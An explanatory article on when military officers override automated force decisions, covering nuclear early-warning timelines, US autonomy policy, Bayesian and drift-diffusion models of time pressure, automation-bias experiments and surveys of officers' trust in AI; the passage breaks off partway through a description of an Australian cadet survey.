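# Human override of automated force decisions: what officers say and what they do under time pressure

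## What it means to override a machine's decision to use force

A person overrides an automated force decision when they reject, stop or reverse what a military machine has recommended or begun. Armed forces use automated systems to detect missile launches, to classify aircraft on radar as friendly or hostile, to propose targets for air strikes and, in some air defences, to fire without waiting for an order. These systems make mistakes, and the standard safeguard is an officer with the authority to refuse what the machine proposes. Most published policies on automated force rely on that officer in some way.

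The power to override is a safeguard only if the officer uses it, and the conditions make that difficult. An officer has minutes to find the error in a false warning of nuclear attack, and may have seconds to catch a wrong identification in air defence. In both cases, most of what the officer knows about the object on the screen comes from the system whose output is in doubt.

### Advice, approval and veto

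People and machines share these decisions in three main ways, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing.

A *decision support system* gives a person an assessment or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Intelligence software might analyze drone video and intercepted calls and list buildings that an enemy unit probably uses, but someone must still order any strike. To override the software, an officer crosses a building off the list, asks for a second source or picks another target. Such overrides need no special control and may leave no trace, so researchers struggle to count them.

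With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot use force until a person approves. A missile battery may track an aircraft, classify it as hostile, calculate when to fire, and then wait. The officer overrides it by withholding approval. Doing nothing is enough to stop the shot, but it may let an attack through if the aircraft turns out to be hostile.

With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles at close range often have such a mode. To override the gun, an officer has to intervene before the rounds arrive, because it will fire if the officer hesitates.

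US policy makes similar distinctions under other names. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. "Operator" is the directive's word for whoever runs the weapon, officer or not. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but it lets the operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If an autonomous weapon lacks that provision, the last chance to override it is before activation.

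Choosing a target and accepting one are less distinct than these labels suggest. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds and identifies possible targets and cues the operator to them, provided that the operator keeps control over selection. By this definition, an operator who accepts every cue has selected every target. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means even as the Pentagon adds AI to its arsenal.

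### From a missile launch to a president's decision

In nuclear warning, a chain runs from sensors and software to a head of state, with several chances for an override in between. *Early warning* means the satellites, radars and crews that detect and assess a possible missile attack. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, said in a January 2025 debate that an intercontinental missile flies for half an hour at most (Breaking Defense, *ChatNC3*). The table shows roughly how the United States would use that half hour. The stages overlap, and the minutes are approximate because governments keep the exact procedures secret.

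| Minutes after launch | What happens | How a person can reject the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Infrared satellites pick up the heat of rocket exhaust, and software flags a possible launch | Nobody has seen the data yet |
| 1 to 4 | A duty crew checks the signal and the state of the sensors, then reports how confident it is that an attack is under way | Report low confidence, or none |
| 4 to 10 | Senior commanders confer by phone and brief the president if they take the warning seriously | Mark the assessment down, or advise the president to wait |
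| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles themselves | Point out that the radars show nothing |
| 10 to 20 | The president decides whether to order a launch | Decline to order one |
| About 30 | Warheads land | Too late |

The president has perhaps six to ten minutes to decide, because officers then need time to authenticate the order and pass it on, and the missiles need time to leave their silos. A submarine firing from near the coast could cut the incoming missile's total flight time to around ten minutes. According to Breaking Defense, the president gives the order by voice rather than by pressing a button. Human officers then pass it down a hierarchy, but nobody can recall a missile after launch.

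These minutes are so tight because of *launch on warning*, which means firing nuclear weapons after early warning has detected an attack but before the attack lands. A country with missiles in fixed silos may fear losing them to a first strike, and launching early avoids that loss. But its leaders must then act on sensor data alone, before any explosion has confirmed the attack. The United States keeps the option open, though its officials say they do not depend on it because submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. Russia's published doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions for nuclear use. If the warning is a *false alarm*, meaning there is no attack, a leader who launches on it starts a nuclear war that waiting for the first detonation would have avoided.

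The main technical protection is a rule, which US officials call dual phenomenology, that two different kinds of sensor should agree before commanders treat a warning as reliable. Satellites detect heat, while radars bounce radio waves off the missiles, so something that causes a false alarm in one will seldom cause one in the other. For example, sunlight reflected off high cloud can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't show up as a missile on radar. But the large warning radars cannot reach beyond the horizon, so officers have only satellite data for about the first ten minutes. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who reported a satellite warning as false in 1983, was in this position.

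*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing US systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches and people interpret the results. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to identify likely missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. That could spare an overloaded crew a lot of sorting, but it could also weaken the two-sensor rule, because a mistake in the combining software would affect both readings.

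Mineiro argued for such tools because each minute spent working out what is happening leaves the person who must decide with less time. Her opponent in the debate, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that established policies on autonomy in weapons, replied that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train them on. He was particularly worried that a system would predict well in peacetime, make its users overconfident, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. The two points are compatible, since faster analysis gives the crew more time to check the system's output even if a long record of good performance makes them less inclined to do so.

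### The rules that count on human judgment

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a separate note from March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person must assess the setting and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own, so the directive does not require a human in the loop to approve each shot.

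The Department of Defense asks designers to make intervention practicable. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. However, the department's directive sets no minimum time for an operator's decision. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from this approval if they defend bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles and engage equipment, not people. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption applies to defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", when the operator has the least time to intervene.

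The directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that recommends targets fits poorly within it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that people still read the directive with a drone or a munition in mind, while the choice of target is moving into the software that directs it. The analysis proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any such software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, but this would still exclude software that only recommends targets.

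On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask what would offset the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft defence bill for 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 90 days ended on 3 September. As far as the public record shows, the department had not published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text was still the latest public one.

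Other governments use similar phrases. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the United Kingdom's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care." Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement of September 2025. These phrases don't specify how many seconds an officer needs or how much doubt justifies a refusal.

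Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. The agreement is a political statement with no means of checking compliance, and it does not settle how far software may shape the warning on which a leader decides.

The American framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, of October 2024, went further. It barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly covers early warning. Trump's June memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The new public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. None of this shows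 that practice has changed. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in executing a president's nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp describe AI in nuclear operations as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

Even a firm rule about the final decision may protect less than it appears to. Isabelle Williams argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) that human control becomes hard to define once leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or once AI has shortened the available time so much that they need it to keep up. An officer with full authority to refuse can still lack independent grounds for doing so.

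### What people think, say and do

Officers can rely on an automated system too much or too little. *Automation bias* is relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. One form is following wrong advice, as when a battery commander fires on a friendly jet because the display labels it hostile. Another is failing to act because no alert came, as when a warning crew overlooks signs of a real launch. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an automated system's advice when following it would have been better. In forecasting experiments, people who watched an algorithm make mistakes often went back to their own judgment, even though the algorithm had made fewer mistakes than they had. The same crew could show automation bias after a year with no alarms and algorithm aversion after a month of false ones.

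To detect either error, a researcher has to compare what people did with what the system got right and wrong. Much research on officers instead asks them about their attitudes, trust or intentions. An *attitude* is a general view, such as disapproval of weapons that choose their own targets. *Trust* is a person's reported expectation that a system will perform reliably. An *intention* is what a person plans to do in a given case, and a report of it in a survey or interview is *stated behaviour*. *Reliance* is what a person does with a system's output, regardless of how much trust they report.

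An officer's view of automated weapons, her trust in a particular system, what she says she would do, and what she does can all differ. She may dislike automated weapons in general but consider her own radar dependable. She may write on a questionnaire that she would want a second source before firing, then approve a shot eleven seconds after the alert because no second source arrived. Researchers studying her attitudes would class her as a sceptic, but they would see from a log of her actions that she followed the machine. Another officer might trust the radar completely and still hold fire because standing orders forbid a shot without visual identification.

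Surveys of officers record their attitudes, trust and intentions, but rules such as Directive 3000.09 depend on reliance, meaning whether officers actually follow the machine's decisions. Do officers who say "I would overrule it" do so when they have to decide?

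## When an override is correct, and what time pressure does to the decision

A warning system that almost never errs can still give mostly false warnings if the attack it watches for is rare enough. To judge an override, we therefore have to ask how likely an attack was when the officer decided, and how bad each kind of mistake would have been. Time pressure limits how much of this an officer can work out.

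### How far to believe a warning

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a warning is true. Take a system with invented numbers. It raises the alarm in 99% of real attacks, and it raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 eight-hour shifts without an attack. Suppose that an attack comes in one shift in 100,000, which is the *prior probability*, meaning the probability before any alarm sounds. With three shifts a day, the crews would see about one attack and ten false alarms in 91 years, so roughly one alarm in eleven would be real. The rule gives the same answer:

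P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 9%

An officer who dismissed every alarm from this system would be right 91% of the time, and would also dismiss the one that mattered.

If the alarm sounds in a crisis, when the officer already puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 100, the same calculation gives a 99% chance that an attack is under way. The arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds of an attack after the alarm equal the odds before it multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely the alarm is to sound when there is an attack than when there isn't. Here the ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900. It turns peacetime odds of 1 to 99,999 into about 1 to 10, and crisis odds of 1 to 99 into 100 to 1.

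Engineers can estimate the likelihood ratio from tests, at least for the faults they have thought of. Nobody can measure the prior, so the officer has to judge it from the political situation. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, for instance if both sides move forces and test missiles, in which case 99% is too high.

A second sensor multiplies the odds again if it fails independently of the first. If a radar with the same error rates also reports missiles, the peacetime probability rises from 9% to 99.9%. If the radar should be able to detect the missiles but reports nothing, the probability falls to 0.1%. This is the argument for the rule that two different kinds of sensor should agree.

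A matching radar alarm is much weaker evidence if the same cause can trigger false alarms on both the satellite and the radar. If it always triggers both, the radar report adds nothing, and the probability that the alarm is real stays at about 9%. If half of the satellite's false alarms also appear on the radar, the probability rises to only 16%. Even if just one in a hundred does, about one double alarm in eleven is false, compared with one in a thousand if the sensors are independent.

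Bayes' rule also gives automation bias a more exact meaning. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) models a person who combines a prior, some evidence of their own and a machine's prediction. *Anchoring* is giving too much weight to one piece of information, such as the machine's prediction, and the model represents this by raising the machine's contribution to a power greater than one. In the peacetime example, an exponent of only 1.25 on the likelihood ratio would lead an officer to put the chance of an attack at 50% instead of 9%. Too large an exponent on the prior will lead an officer who is sure that no attack is coming to reject sound warnings.

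### How sure an officer has to be

The probability of an attack does not settle what to do about it. Call that probability p. Let F be the cost of launching when there is no attack, and M the cost of holding fire when there is one, each compared with the right choice in the same situation. Launching carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding fire carries an expected cost of p × M. Launching is the better choice only if the second is larger, which rearranges to:

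p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M

In signal detection theory, the mathematics of acting on uncertain evidence, how sure an officer must be before launching depends on how much worse a false launch would be than a missed attack. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the officer needs odds of 100 to 1 that the attack is real, or a probability of about 99%.

For nuclear weapons, F is a nuclear war that waiting would have avoided. M is only what a country loses by retaliating later and with fewer missiles, because launching does not stop the incoming warheads. That loss is limited if the country has submarines safe at sea, so the threshold for launching should be very high. A government that expected to lose its whole arsenal on the ground might set it lower.

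In air defence, wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire can do similar harm. Imagine a ship with 300 people aboard and an approaching aircraft that is either an attacker able to sink it or an airliner carrying 200. Counting lives alone, F ÷ M is 200 ÷ 300, and the captain should fire at any probability of attack above 40%. For a captain who counts the killing of civilians three times as heavily, the threshold is 67%. If the evidence puts the probability at 50%, the first captain fires and the second holds, even though both have read the display correctly. Captains who agree about the harms could also reach different decisions because they start from different priors. Commanders can narrow such differences by writing a threshold into the rules of engagement, but somebody still has to estimate p.

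By this standard, an override can be correct and still turn out badly. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues point out that when an aid is more accurate than its user, always following it can be the best policy, even though researchers will then class each of the aid's errors as misuse by the user.

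*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the combined accuracy of a machine and a person who forms a view, sees the machine's view and then decides whether to switch. The pair is right when both were right, when the person was right and kept their answer against a wrong machine, or when the person was wrong and accepted a correction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the person is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, with independent errors. If the person accepts 70% of the good corrections and 40% of the bad ones, the pair is right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the machine alone. If the person accepts 90% of the good and 70% of the bad, the pair is right 91% of the time. So when the machine is the better judge, agreeing with it more readily can raise accuracy even though the person also accepts more of its errors. But accuracy weights all errors equally, so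 this result doesn't apply to a decision in which one error is a hundred times worse than the other.

### What less time does to a judgment

Psychologists model quick decisions as a process of gathering noisy evidence until there is enough to choose. An officer watching a radar track might notice a descent, then a change of speed, then a friendly transponder code, and each observation pushes the judgment one way or the other. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a single number x tracks the balance of evidence. It starts at zero and wanders until it reaches one of two bounds, +a for the right answer or −a for the wrong one. In each short interval dt it changes by:

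dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift, the average pull of the evidence toward the right answer. The noise has size s, and dW is a random step. From a neutral start, the chance of finishing at the wrong bound is:

P(error) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2va/s²))

With v = 1, s = 1 and a = 1, the person errs 12% of the time. The distance to the bounds represents caution. As Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) explain in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, waiting for more evidence lets random fluctuations average out. A person in a hurry decides on less evidence. If the bounds halve to 0.5, the average decision takes about 70% less time and errors rise from 12% to 27%, even though the evidence and the person's ability to read it are the same.

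Suppose that a machine's advice moves the starting point, so that the person begins partway toward the recommended answer. With a start at z, the chance of error becomes:

P(error) = (e^(−2vz/s²) − e^(−2va/s²)) ÷ (e^(2va/s²) − e^(−2va/s²))

The table gives the results when advice moves the start halfway to the bound it favours.

| Machine advice | Errors with bounds at 1 | Errors with bounds at 0.5 |
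|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 27% |
| Correct | 3% | 10% |
| Wrong | 36% | 54% |
| Correct nine times in ten | 6% | 15% |

Averaged over all cases, the advice reduces errors, and it reduces them more when the person is hurried. But when the advice is wrong, a hurried person errs more than half the time. An armed force that measured only average accuracy could easily miss this, because the advice is wrong in only a tenth of the cases.

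It is an open question whether advice works by moving the starting point. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that users accustomed to fluent AI output start close to acceptance. Strickland and colleagues had already looked for a similar effect in a simulated air traffic control task. They gave 24 people, mostly in their early twenties, up to eight seconds to say whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 decisions, half with an aid that was right 90% of the time. People were right 89% of the time without the aid, 94% when the aid was right and 73% when it was wrong.

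The response times suggest a different mechanism. Correct answers took 2.08 seconds with correct advice and 2.03 without any, whereas a head start should have made people faster when they agreed with the advice. People who correctly rejected wrong advice took 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 for matched decisions without advice. The researchers used a related model in which evidence for each answer builds up separately. It fitted best when advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the answer the machine had not recommended, and they found no support for a head start.

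In the drift-diffusion model, the nearest equivalent is a weaker drift. If wrong advice halves the drift to 0.5, errors are 27% with the wide bounds and 38% with the narrow ones. The exact percentages depend on the mechanism, but haste makes wrong advice more dangerous under either one. The experiment also shows that a correct override can take longer than an unaided decision. An extra half second hardly matters to a warning crew with several minutes, but it could matter to someone supervising a gun that fires by itself.

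### Why a more reliable system's errors are harder to catch

The people in that experiment were about as accurate as their aid, and the scoring penalised them heavily for accepting its mistakes. Strickland and colleagues report in their 2026 tutorial, which summarises this line of work, that when an aid is more reliable than its users, they start to let its advice push them directly toward the recommended answer, as well as slow them in choosing the alternative.

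Following the machine before looking at the evidence can be quite reasonable. In the drift-diffusion example, a person with bounds at 1 decides once the odds reach 7.4 to 1, or 88% certainty. If the machine is right nine times in ten, its recommendation alone puts the odds at 9 to 1, which is already past that threshold.

Checking also costs time, and the return falls as the machine improves. If a check takes 20 seconds and the machine errs once in ten cases, a perfect checker finds an error for every 200 seconds of work. If the machine errs once in a thousand, each error costs over five and a half hours of checking. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, engineering models of supervision assume that people do weigh costs and benefits in this way, attending to information according to its expected value and the effort of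 getting it. Operators also accept advice more readily when they judge the system to be reliable, as Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) note in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*

This kind of inattention may occur even when the operator has only one task. Researchers long thought that it needed a competing task, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias in single tasks too, typically diagnostic tasks in which checking the machine's answer was complicated. A missile warning crew has a diagnostic task of this kind, so freeing the crew from other duties may not be enough to keep it vigilant. The evidence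 is patchy, however. Few of the 40 studies tested the bias statistically against a control condition, and in a later experiment on drug prescribing, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected the number of automation bias errors.

Experts who can do a task well by themselves may fail at it when a machine gives them the wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On cases with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The early run of correct suggestions may have contributed to the fall, but the experiment can't show how much because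 it had no comparison group that saw errors from the start.

A more reliable machine is still preferable, even if its operator catches a smaller share of its errors. If a machine errs in 10% of cases and its operator catches half of the errors, 5% of cases end badly. If a better machine errs in 1% of cases and its operator catches only a tenth of the errors, 0.9% end badly. Accepting a weaker human safeguard in exchange for fewer machine errors makes sense if each error does limited harm. It is harder to accept if a single uncaught error could start a nuclear war, because the officer is there to catch that error.

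Greater reliability can also change which decision is correct. If engineers cut the invented warning system's false alarms from one in 10,000 shifts to one in a million, the probability that a peacetime alarm is real rises from 9% to 91%. An officer who kept dismissing alarms out of habit would then usually be wrong. But the new rate amounts to about one false alarm every nine centuries, so no crew could confirm it from experience or learn what the remaining false alarms look like.

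### What experiments with a time limit have found

Findings on how time pressure affects reliance on tools are mixed. *Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that it makes people rely more on external tools. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that time constraints can either worsen or reduce automation bias, and the experiments give some idea of when each happens.

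Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked members of the public to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules. An AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. The researchers counted a person as over-relying when they gave the same wrong or second-best answer as the AI. Half of the 316 people in the main experiment worked against a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle.

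When the AI's suggestion came with the puzzle, the timer raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%. When people had to commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion, over-reliance rose only from 36% to 44%. Under the timer, people who saw the suggestion with the puzzle still did better than people without any AI, getting 74% of the available marks compared with 51%.

Time pressure can also make people rely on a machine less. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which everyone answered once alone and could then revise after seeing the machine's advice. Cutting the time for the first look had no consistent effect on reliance, but cutting the time for revision usually reduced it, probably because people who run out of time to reconsider keep the answer they already gave. If the machine's answer is shown from the start, however, the quickest response is to agree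 with it.

Military systems differ in a similar way. If the officer runs out of time, a system with a human in the loop doesn't fire, while one with a human on the loop does. Time pressure might therefore cause too many refusals in the first design and too few in the second, whatever the officer thinks of the machine. None of these experiments compared the two designs under time pressure.

Time pressure also affects the decision through confidence. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both photographs were of the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer of a system they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their answer in 17.7% of cases after two seconds and 14.8% after ten. Much of that increase was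 sensible, because participants who had less time made more errors that needed correcting. People who had been guessing switched to the system's answer about 30% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. For people who had been sure, the figure was 6.7% in both cases. Participants used their own doubt to judge whether the system was right, and this misled them when it was wrong.

It is unclear whether time pressure made participants accept more of the machine's errors. When the machine was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy by 44% after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look. The difference was not statistically significant, but each condition had only two machine errors, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

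*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results among specialists. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. They relied on the AI more when time was limited, and the more experienced experts relied on it less. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier pathology paper from the same group, measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). Average reliance was 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one.

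High stakes and short deadlines affect decisions differently. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), time pressure led people to rely on AI advice more and use it less well. People threatened with losing money instead spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, but used it no better overall. An officer deciding whether to fire faces both pressures at once, and a laboratory can reproduce the deadline far more easily than the stakes.

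In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. The study found no significant rise in over-reliance during the timed blocks. People who had worked under time pressure kept working faster after it was removed. In both experiments, people who over-relied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Personality questionnaires barely predicted who would over-rely, and people's own ratings of how they perform under time pressure were only weakly related to what they did.

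## What officers say in surveys about automated force

Researchers have surveyed officers about automated force only a few times. They have asked whether officers trust such systems, support adopting them or would deploy alongside them, but not whether an officer would reject a particular warning or target. Officers and cadets in several countries prefer machines that help a person decide over machines that kill without a person's approval. The apparent strength of that preference depends heavily on the question asked.

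### Trust among senior American officers

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, surveyed officers studying at the Army War College and the Naval War College to learn which features of a military AI system make them trust it (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old, and the US military draws its future generals and admirals from such officers.

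He used a *conjoint experiment*, a method that market researchers also use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Each officer read nine short descriptions of an imaginary military technology and rated every one. Software assembled the descriptions at random from nine features:

- where the system operated (on the ground, in the air or in space)
- its purpose, such as strikes or collecting intelligence
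- its precision
- how much control people kept
- how many civilians died
- how many American soldiers it saved
- how much it contributed to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

One officer might read about a fully autonomous ground system that carries out precise strikes, kills no more than two civilians and has no regulator. The next description might also involve precise strikes but differ in every other feature. Because the features vary at random, a researcher can compare the average rating of descriptions with full autonomy to the average for those with shared control, and expect differences in the other features to roughly cancel out.

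The officers read that US Army forces in a large war "adopt a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary". They rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), and Lushenko rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he reported nearly one hundred high-quality responses, which gave him over 800 ratings. That is enough to estimate the averages fairly closely, but they come from only about a hundred people, who he warns do not represent the US military as a whole.

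| Feature of the imagined system | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Control shared between person and machine | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| High contribution to the mission | 0.67 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | 0.58 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0.47 |

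Officers' trust in a system was 0.09 lower under full autonomy than under shared control. The difference is statistically significant, but it is only about a third of a step on the original five-point scale, and average trust was above neutral in both cases. Officers also trusted systems operated entirely by hand less than those under shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. Lushenko estimated a larger fall in trust, 0.12, for full autonomy and strikes in combination.

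Precision affected trust about as much as autonomy did. Raising precision from moderate to maximum increased trust by 0.11. If the two effects add together, officers would trust a very precise autonomous system about as much as a moderately precise one under shared control. But in written comments, one officer said, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," and another said that AI should not make the final decision to go ahead. An average of 0.59 can include officers who would refuse every autonomous weapon and others who would accept most of them.

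Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on trust. Raising the number of deaths from the lowest level (two at most) to the highest cut trust by 0.31, more than three times the effect of full autonomy. One officer was willing to accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, which in signal detection theory amounts to giving a weight to each kind of mistake.

But the officers knew the death toll before they rated the system. Someone deciding whether to stop a strike has to estimate the toll, often from the output of the machine that proposed the strike. The officers also knew the imagined system's precision, which a real operator has to infer from tests and experience. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which systems officers would want, but weaker evidence about whether they would notice that a system they already had was wrong.

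The 2026 article presents the ratings as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, meaning decisions about whether and how to use force abroad. But the officers had read about a technology that an army uses in the field, and Lushenko's earlier article treated the same survey as evidence about trust on the battlefield. He argues that senior officers probably weigh similar considerations at every level, and invites anyone who disagrees to rerun the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Without such a test, the ratings are weak evidence about how a commander would assess a nuclear warning.

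Lushenko also checked whether the answers were stable by showing each officer the same description before and after the nine main ones. The two ratings agreed 87% of the time, which is good for a survey, but roughly one answer in eight changed within a few minutes with no new information.

### Supporting a system without trusting it

In the same month and at the same two colleges, Lushenko ran another experiment that measured support as well as trust. He described it in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2023. He randomly assigned each officer to one of five groups. Four groups read about AI used either on the battlefield or in strategic planning, under either human or machine control. The fifth read a baseline scenario that specified neither where the AI was used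 nor who controlled it. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

When machines controlled strategy, officers' trust was 18.8% below the baseline and their support was 18.3% below it. Trust was still 10.5% below the baseline when people controlled strategy. But support for machine control on the battlefield, which Lushenko calls "minotaur warfare", was about 6.5% above the baseline. That was the highest support of the four, and significantly higher than the same officers' trust in minotaur warfare.

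These officers would express more support for the system than trust in it. Both answers would be honest, because support is partly a judgment about what the army needs. An officer can want a weapon because a rival has it, or because it shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it, and still doubt that it will work as promised.

Officers who support a system they don't trust could behave in different ways. One who backs an unreliable system for lack of a better one may watch it closely and overrule it often. Another may back it because her superiors want it, and may also be reluctant to contradict it in front of them. Lushenko leans towards the second explanation and suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. In the 2024 podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, he said of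 the finding that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". The ratings fit either explanation, because Lushenko did not ask the officers how they would treat the system's output.

A single question about support therefore cannot measure trust, and a question about trust is a similarly weak measure of reliance. The 2026 article defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but the officers reported only the expectation.

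### Cadets in the United States and Australia

The junior officers who will operate many of these systems are a generation younger than war college students. In November 2023 Lushenko repeated his conjoint experiment with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains American university students to become officers. They gave over 4,000 ratings. He reported for the Modern War Institute that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, including ones that would misidentify more targets, particularly if the system contributed a lot to the mission.

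If they acted on those answers, the cadets would tolerate more of the errors that an override is supposed to catch. But they differed from the senior officers in age, rank, experience of war and stage of career, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. The effect of age on trust is also uncertain. Lushenko expected older officers to be wary of AI, but he also cites research in which people born between 1997 and 2007 were sceptical of it. Among the senior officers, rank made only a limited difference to trust.

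*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examined the common assumption that young soldiers will readily trust AI. In the podcast, Lushenko said they had found that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they already trust AI in strategic decisions. Sparrow was wary of deferring to people who have grown up with computers, because they may have become less critical of the technology without understanding it any better. Training cadets to trust a system improves their decisions only if the system is reliable enough to justify that trust. Samotin (2026) therefore tested 236 West Point cadets for automation bias as well as asking about their attitudes.

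The largest survey of future officers is Australian, and its respondents sound more reluctant. For *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) questioned more than 800 cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Nearly all were aged 18 to 24. The researchers asked whether they would deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", and described robots with four levels of independence.

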